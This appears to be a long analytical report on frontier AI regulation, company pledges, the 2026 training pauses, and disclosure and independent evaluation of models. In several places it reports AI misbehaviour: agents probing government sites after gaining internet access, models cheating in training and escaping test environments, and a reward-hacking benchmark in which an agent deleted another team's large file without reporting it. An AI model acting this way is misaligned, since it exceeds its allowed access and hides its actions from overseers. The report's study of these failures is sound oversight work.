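Governor Gavin Newsom now supports much of what he vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.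 Newsom has already signed two narrower laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems independently and the other creating a register of AI auditors.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law has lower fines but adds a dedicated office to oversee developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

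The federal government has tried to stop this spread. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026, when Newsom proposed to strengthen it.

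Supporters of a federal override argue that developers sell the same model in every state, and that complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive without making anyone safer. The argument has some merit in principle, but the three states' laws are similar enough that one framework could meet most of the requirements of all three. Unless Congress passed its own rules, an override would also remove binding requirements without replacing them, because the federal testing scheme is voluntary.

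### China and South Korea

China requires official checks before many AI services launch, which the American state laws do not. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can order corrections or suspend a service, and it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

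These checks mainly cover the content a model produces. A national standard calls for companies to test for discrimination, privacy violations and content that threatens state power, among other things. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. Official guidance discusses loss of control and weapons but is not binding. The Measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal use, and the EU's rules may not either.

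South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the European model. Developers of systems trained with the most compute must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. But the compute threshold is only one of several conditions for these duties to apply. The penalty is a tiny fine of at most 30 million won, which a developer would face only if it ignored the ministry's order to comply. A large foreign company must also appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact.

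### Frameworks, safety cases and whistleblowers

A safety framework sets out a developer's "if-then" commitments in writing. Developers wrote such frameworks before any law required them. SB 53 makes the commitments legally binding on large developers, which can be fined for breaking their own published frameworks. They can revise a framework, but must publish any significant change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

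This arrangement lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also encourages companies to write vague policies, because specific promises carry more legal risk. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was about OpenAI's wording, and California had no standard of its own to settle it, a problem that the baseline standards Newsom now recommends would help address.

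Safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer, have long been required by law in other industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation, and an operator may not start work until the regulator has accepted it. None of the AI laws in this section goes that far. The report that signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office comes closest, because it must justify the decision to release a model, but the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

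Regulators also need to hear about problems that developers don't report. After the Hugging Face break-in, the European Parliament's Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高. Whistleblower laws ban retaliation against employees who report such problems.

SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law, which matters because much dangerous AI development is legal. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it how they are responding. However, the whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer who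 discovered a danger during other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff, but it protects only reports of breaches of the law, which leaves out dangers that are legal. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool, though European employment protections do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

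### Counting operations

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because large amounts of it have gone with high capability. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count.

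Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 2.4 times the EU's threshold but only 24% of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission and meet the duties of Article 55, but the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. To reach 10²⁶ operations with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. Later training also counts towards both thresholds, but even if it doubled the total, the model would still be below half of California's threshold.

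Many of the best models may be in this gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes later training. A commenter on the post points out that because Kaplan said "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

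Anthropic would still have some duties under SB 53. A company that trains even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must have a framework. But the duties to publish a report at release and to report critical incidents apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover a powerful Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that kept all its models just below 10²⁶ would not be subject to the law at all.

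Progress in algorithms makes compute thresholds less effective every year. Suppose that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ about a month later. Developers can also avoid a threshold through distillation, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability without repeating its training. New York's original bill would have covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make.

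The EU's threshold probably still covers most frontier models, though Kaplan's statement sets no lower bound and backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. California's and South Korea's thresholds already look too high to work when applied to individual models. Legislators could lower them, but as computing gets cheaper, a low threshold also covers more developers whose models are far from the frontier. The EU lets such developers argue for an exemption, and it can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold.

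### Other triggers

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking. This rule would cover a small, efficient model and exempt a large, harmless one. But someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied, and the previous section showed how easily tests miss an ability. The duties would also begin only after the test results were available.

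Company size is much easier to establish, and a trigger based on it can cover all of a developer's models at once. SB 53's revenue test protects small firms from the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. A spending test is better at covering such a laboratory. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A cost threshold for a single training run would become outdated as costs fell, just as a compute threshold does, and a developer could divide its costs among several projects. A threshold based on total yearly spending on AI research would be harder to avoid, but regulators would need access to the developer's accounts.

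OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a further measure, pretraining loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He suggested it for voluntary limits set by companies, but a law could use it too. Kaplan objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and work as assistants. His figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks.

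Kaplan would measure a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and the share of AI development done by AI, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. This combination makes sense as a basis for the strictest duties, but it is too elaborate for deciding who must register with a regulator. A law could use spending or a low compute threshold for registration, where a mistake means little more than paperwork for a developer, and keep capability tests for decisions about what the developer may release.

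### Effects beyond the border

A law can affect companies outside its territory if it applies to everyone who sells there, or if other legislatures copy it. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the AI Office's questions about break-ins during their own tests. SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. A frontier model is also too expensive to train separately for each market, so when a developer makes the model itself safer to comply with the AI Act, customers outside Europe benefit too.

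There is less evidence that foreign law has changed what developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code, but they already had safety frameworks, so signing may have required little change. Meta refused to sign, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. China's content rules have had little effect abroad, where anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can retrain it to discuss forbidden topics.

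After complaints from industry and the American government, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left its rules for frontier models in place. The Commission is preparing investigations into conduct inside American companies, which would be a harder test of the frontier rules' reach abroad. The signatures on the Code do not establish that European law has changed frontier development in the United States. It will have done so if the Commission makes OpenAI or Anthropic change how they contain their models during testing.

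## Company pledges and voluntary pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back important work without a government order. Voluntary promises, including the "if-then" commitments in safety frameworks, rely on a company's fear of damaging its reputation instead of on fines. If a commitment's trigger occurs and the company does nothing, it should lose the trust of customers, employees and investors.

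Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach this level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The pledge to strengthen safeguards worked as designed, though OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the level and which safeguards were enough.

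Companies also set rules for when their own staff must pause training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules that OpenAI announced in August, under which automated monitors should alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training. The teams must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This leaves little room for argument, since doubt alone is enough to stop the run. But outsiders cannot see the alarm, so ignoring it would damage OpenAI's reputation only if someone told them.

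### From the White House to Dumfries House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Few of the commitments included a number or a deadline, so a company could do very little and still claim to have kept them.

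Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to choose its own thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

In September 2026 developers agreed a further set of promises with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which now has deadlines. Besides hiring outside auditors, the companies are to set up internal safety teams by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

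The newest pledge is much vaguer. In September 2026, King Charles gathered technology leaders at Dumfries House, his Scottish estate. The talks led to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published on 4 December. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. The principles call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for people to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). LaCasse writes of signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document lists none and has no means of enforcement. The principles are so general that it is hard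 to think of an event that would prove a company had broken them.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the commitment, and companies have some reason to be quiet about their security. Still, if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise, the company does not risk its reputation by breaking it.

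Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation group METR. Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the eight that had not.

The published frameworks also differ in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although willingness to stop was the most demanding commitment the companies had made in Seoul.

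The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The index covers safety practices in general, so a company can get a poor grade for not doing something it never promised to do.

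### Rewriting the promise

A company can also escape a promise by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its framework, not to train a model unless it already had adequate safeguards for it. Anthropic's Kaplan told *Time* magazine that promising to stop alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Both changes made one company's restraint depend on the restraint of others, which is how one would expect competition to weaken a promise.

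Some revision of company pledges is reasonable. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was revising its framework again because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The revision may make the rules stricter. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration for now. But a company is most likely to notice a rule's faults when the rule starts to hurt its interests, and the same company decides whether those faults are real.

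### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had already halted some training for two weeks that summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

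During the pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). When training resumed, frontier runs no longer had live internet access. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

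OpenAI's pause lasted only eleven days, but the company used it to change how it trains models. Its weakness as a model for others is that OpenAI alone judged when its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders also could not be sure when the pause began. Condon reported that the decision to pause came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, five days later than the start date OpenAI has since given.

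Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

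### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that those six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably slightly too low.

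The estimate is so small because research goes on during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve their algorithms and use existing models to write code, and they can put what they learn into the new model once pretraining starts. What they lose is mainly the help that the new model would have given them for six weeks. The group's simulation is much more detailed, but a rough calculation gives the idea. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, then 42 days without it cost

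42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of research.

A model that made research 50% faster would raise the loss to 21 days, so the same delay would matter far more once AI does most of the research.

Competitors reduce the effect further. If the nearest competitor is three weeks behind Anthropic and does not slow down, even a delay that set Anthropic back a full six weeks would postpone the arrival of a dangerous capability by three weeks at most, because the competitor would get there first. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for one company and still hardly change when the world first has to deal with the technology.

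Lifland expects more from another Anthropic promise, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. If this wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect is larger because the wait recurs with every new model, and slower research on one model also delays the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

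Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

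Delay is a poor measure of what Anthropic says it wants from the six weeks, though. Better security for model weights would be worth having even without any delay, since a thief who copied the weights would have the model without training it, and Anthropic would lose whatever lead had allowed it to slow down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. And a company that has stopped once knows better how to do it again, a benefit Lifland also sees in the 14-day wait. It will not be clear until January at the earliest whether security and alignment have improved. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and would be well placed to check.

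### Whether voluntary restraint is enough

Amodei's case for voluntary action rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert the same pressure. The spread of safety frameworks, from the first in September 2023 to 12 by the end of 2025, fits this account, although the Seoul summit and the prospect of regulation also encouraged it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), but one morning's trading is only weak evidence that investors don't punish restraint.

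In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic stays at the front of the industry to influence it, but in doing so also speeds up its rivals' race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Amodei admits that leading the field accelerates it, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

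Many employees doubt that any one company can slow down much alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, after OpenAI's pause, President Trump said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

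If AI companies paused together, none would lose ground to the others. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described how such a pause could work. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work. The developers would then analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they reached agreed safety thresholds.

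The scheme requires a company to tell its competitors about its worst problem, and competition law may forbid rivals to agree on holding back their products. It also needs a trigger that nobody can game. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a limit on pretraining loss, but this would be hard to protect from gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

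The pauses of 2026 refute the strongest version of the pessimists' argument, which is that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies slow down once they think the danger is great enough. But both companies chose how long to stop, and neither had to keep waiting while a rival overtook it. Staying paused would be much harder in that situation, and the clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote suggest they might not do it.

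Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. His essay proposes legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China. He rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. If both are right, even a pause by every American developer would end too soon unless China also slowed down.

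## What developers disclose about their models

Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept its promises only if they know something about its models. Developers may publish this information, give independent evaluators access or inform a government in confidence.

Public disclosure lets anyone compare a developer's claims with the behaviour of a released model. Independent evaluators and governments can also compare those claims with the company's internal evidence. A government may have the power to act on what it finds, but the public often learns little of what the company disclosed to it. The White House testing framework, for example, remains unpublished, and the summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires go to a state office. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the non-profit Partnership on AI objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly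 favour private disclosure, which it thinks cannot create public trust on its own.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The evaluation group METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public version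 was accurate, but its readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

### Inside a system card

System cards are the main public account of a new model. In November 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

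Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card in order. The card begins with a short account of training that has hardly changed from earlier cards, followed by the tests for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic's safety framework requires. In one biological exercise, 16 participants used Mythos on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the weaker Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

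Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have reached it. Without that number, readers can follow the trend from one card to the next but cannot check the decision. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's separate conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, because METR had estimated only days earlier that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

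Later sections of the card cover hacking, safeguards and the safety of AI agents, including their resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The longest part is about alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It covers cheating during training, behaviour in pilot use, escapes from test environments, examinations of the model's internal workings, and tests by UK AISI. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

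An outsider could repeat only some of this work:

| Claim in the card | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Fable resists jailbreaks and prompt injection | A customer account and a good set of attacks |
| Mythos helps people with difficult biology | Approved access, expert participants and graders |
| The model cheated in certain ways during training | Anthropic's training records |
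| Its internal workings show certain patterns | The model's weights, or tools that Anthropic runs for the tester |

Even the claims in the first row are hard to reproduce exactly, because the result depends on which attacks the tester uses.

Cards also contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and corrected it two days later. It had named the wrong model in several figures and given the wrong setting for the best result reported on one test. The errors were small and Anthropic listed them openly, but readers without the underlying data would have had trouble finding some of them.

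### An American and a Chinese developer

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes much of what Anthropic keeps secret. Its technical report for V3, the model from which it built its reasoning model R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the formula from the section on laws, anyone can estimate the training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

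or about a third of the EU's threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude, because the company treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive.

Anthropic discloses far more about safety than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a detailed account of its training but without tests for dangerous capabilities comparable to those in a system card. It added safety tests to the version of the paper that *Nature* published that September. Since DeepSeek also published R1's weights, other people could run their own tests, including tests of the model's internal workings. Some of this work happens in China. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers agents that copy themselves and agents that go wrong as they extend their own memory and tools. But tests that outsiders run after the weights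 are published cannot influence the decision to publish them.

### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Researchers, mostly at American universities, use 100 indicators that cover how each company built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

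The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest that year with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after release.

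Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The ranking within one year is therefore more reliable than the trend across years. The ranking also measures transparency rather than safety. IBM does not compete at the frontier, so it has fewer dangerous capabilities to report and fewer secrets to protect.

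A company can also disclose a great deal and still argue badly, and an index that awards a point for each disclosure would miss this. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that part of the evidence, a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because respondents to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

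In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process after that year's summit in Japan. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has run a public questionnaire based on the code. Companies use it to describe, among other things, how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content.

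When the OECD analysed the first filings in September 2025, 20 organisations had reported. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, but no Chinese frontier developer. The filings are hard to compare. Companies answer open questions in their own words, mostly about the whole organisation rather than a particular model, and the OECD neither scores nor verifies the answers. Two companies can both report that they test their models by attacking them before release, even if one spends an afternoon on it and the other three months. The questionnaire is more useful for finding out whether a company has a procedure at all.

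### How independent evaluators get access

METR recently studied Anthropic in much more depth than a customer could. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

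METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers in the benchmark analysis, it got a factor of 1.4. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Readers have to take its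 word for much of the argument, but they can tell which parts from a table METR added, which lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic describes the arrangement as employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic expects independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

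Evaluators have different rules about funding. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts none from AI companies or employees of frontier developers, though those companies give it large amounts of free model access. Transluce, another non-profit, accepts money from these employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce has carried out no paid evaluations. Gray Swan, whose tests appear below, is a start-up that sells AI security products, so the developers it ranks are also potential customers.

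Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks such rules leave evaluators captured. The paper criticizes AEF-1, a standard that requires members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, to have a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The association could fix these gaps by rewriting the standard. It would have more trouble addressing Bak-Coleman's objection that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

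METR criticised Anthropic's Risk Report in May and had people working inside the company by August, which is some evidence against the worst suspicions about evaluators' independence. But Anthropic could have refused METR access. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors will also depend on the companies they audit. A legal right of access would give evaluators more independence than any rule about shareholdings.

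### One test for many models

Developers design most of the tests in their own system cards, so readers cannot directly compare the results in two cards. Developers adapt even the measures they share. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI each report their own version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Mowshowitz's summary of the Claude card show.

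On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan runs new releases on the same benchmarks and publishes every result. The site already has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. An agent might tamper with the scoring program, meet the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or cross a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

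Gray Swan put each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. Its figures, together with those that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports, include these:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
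| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
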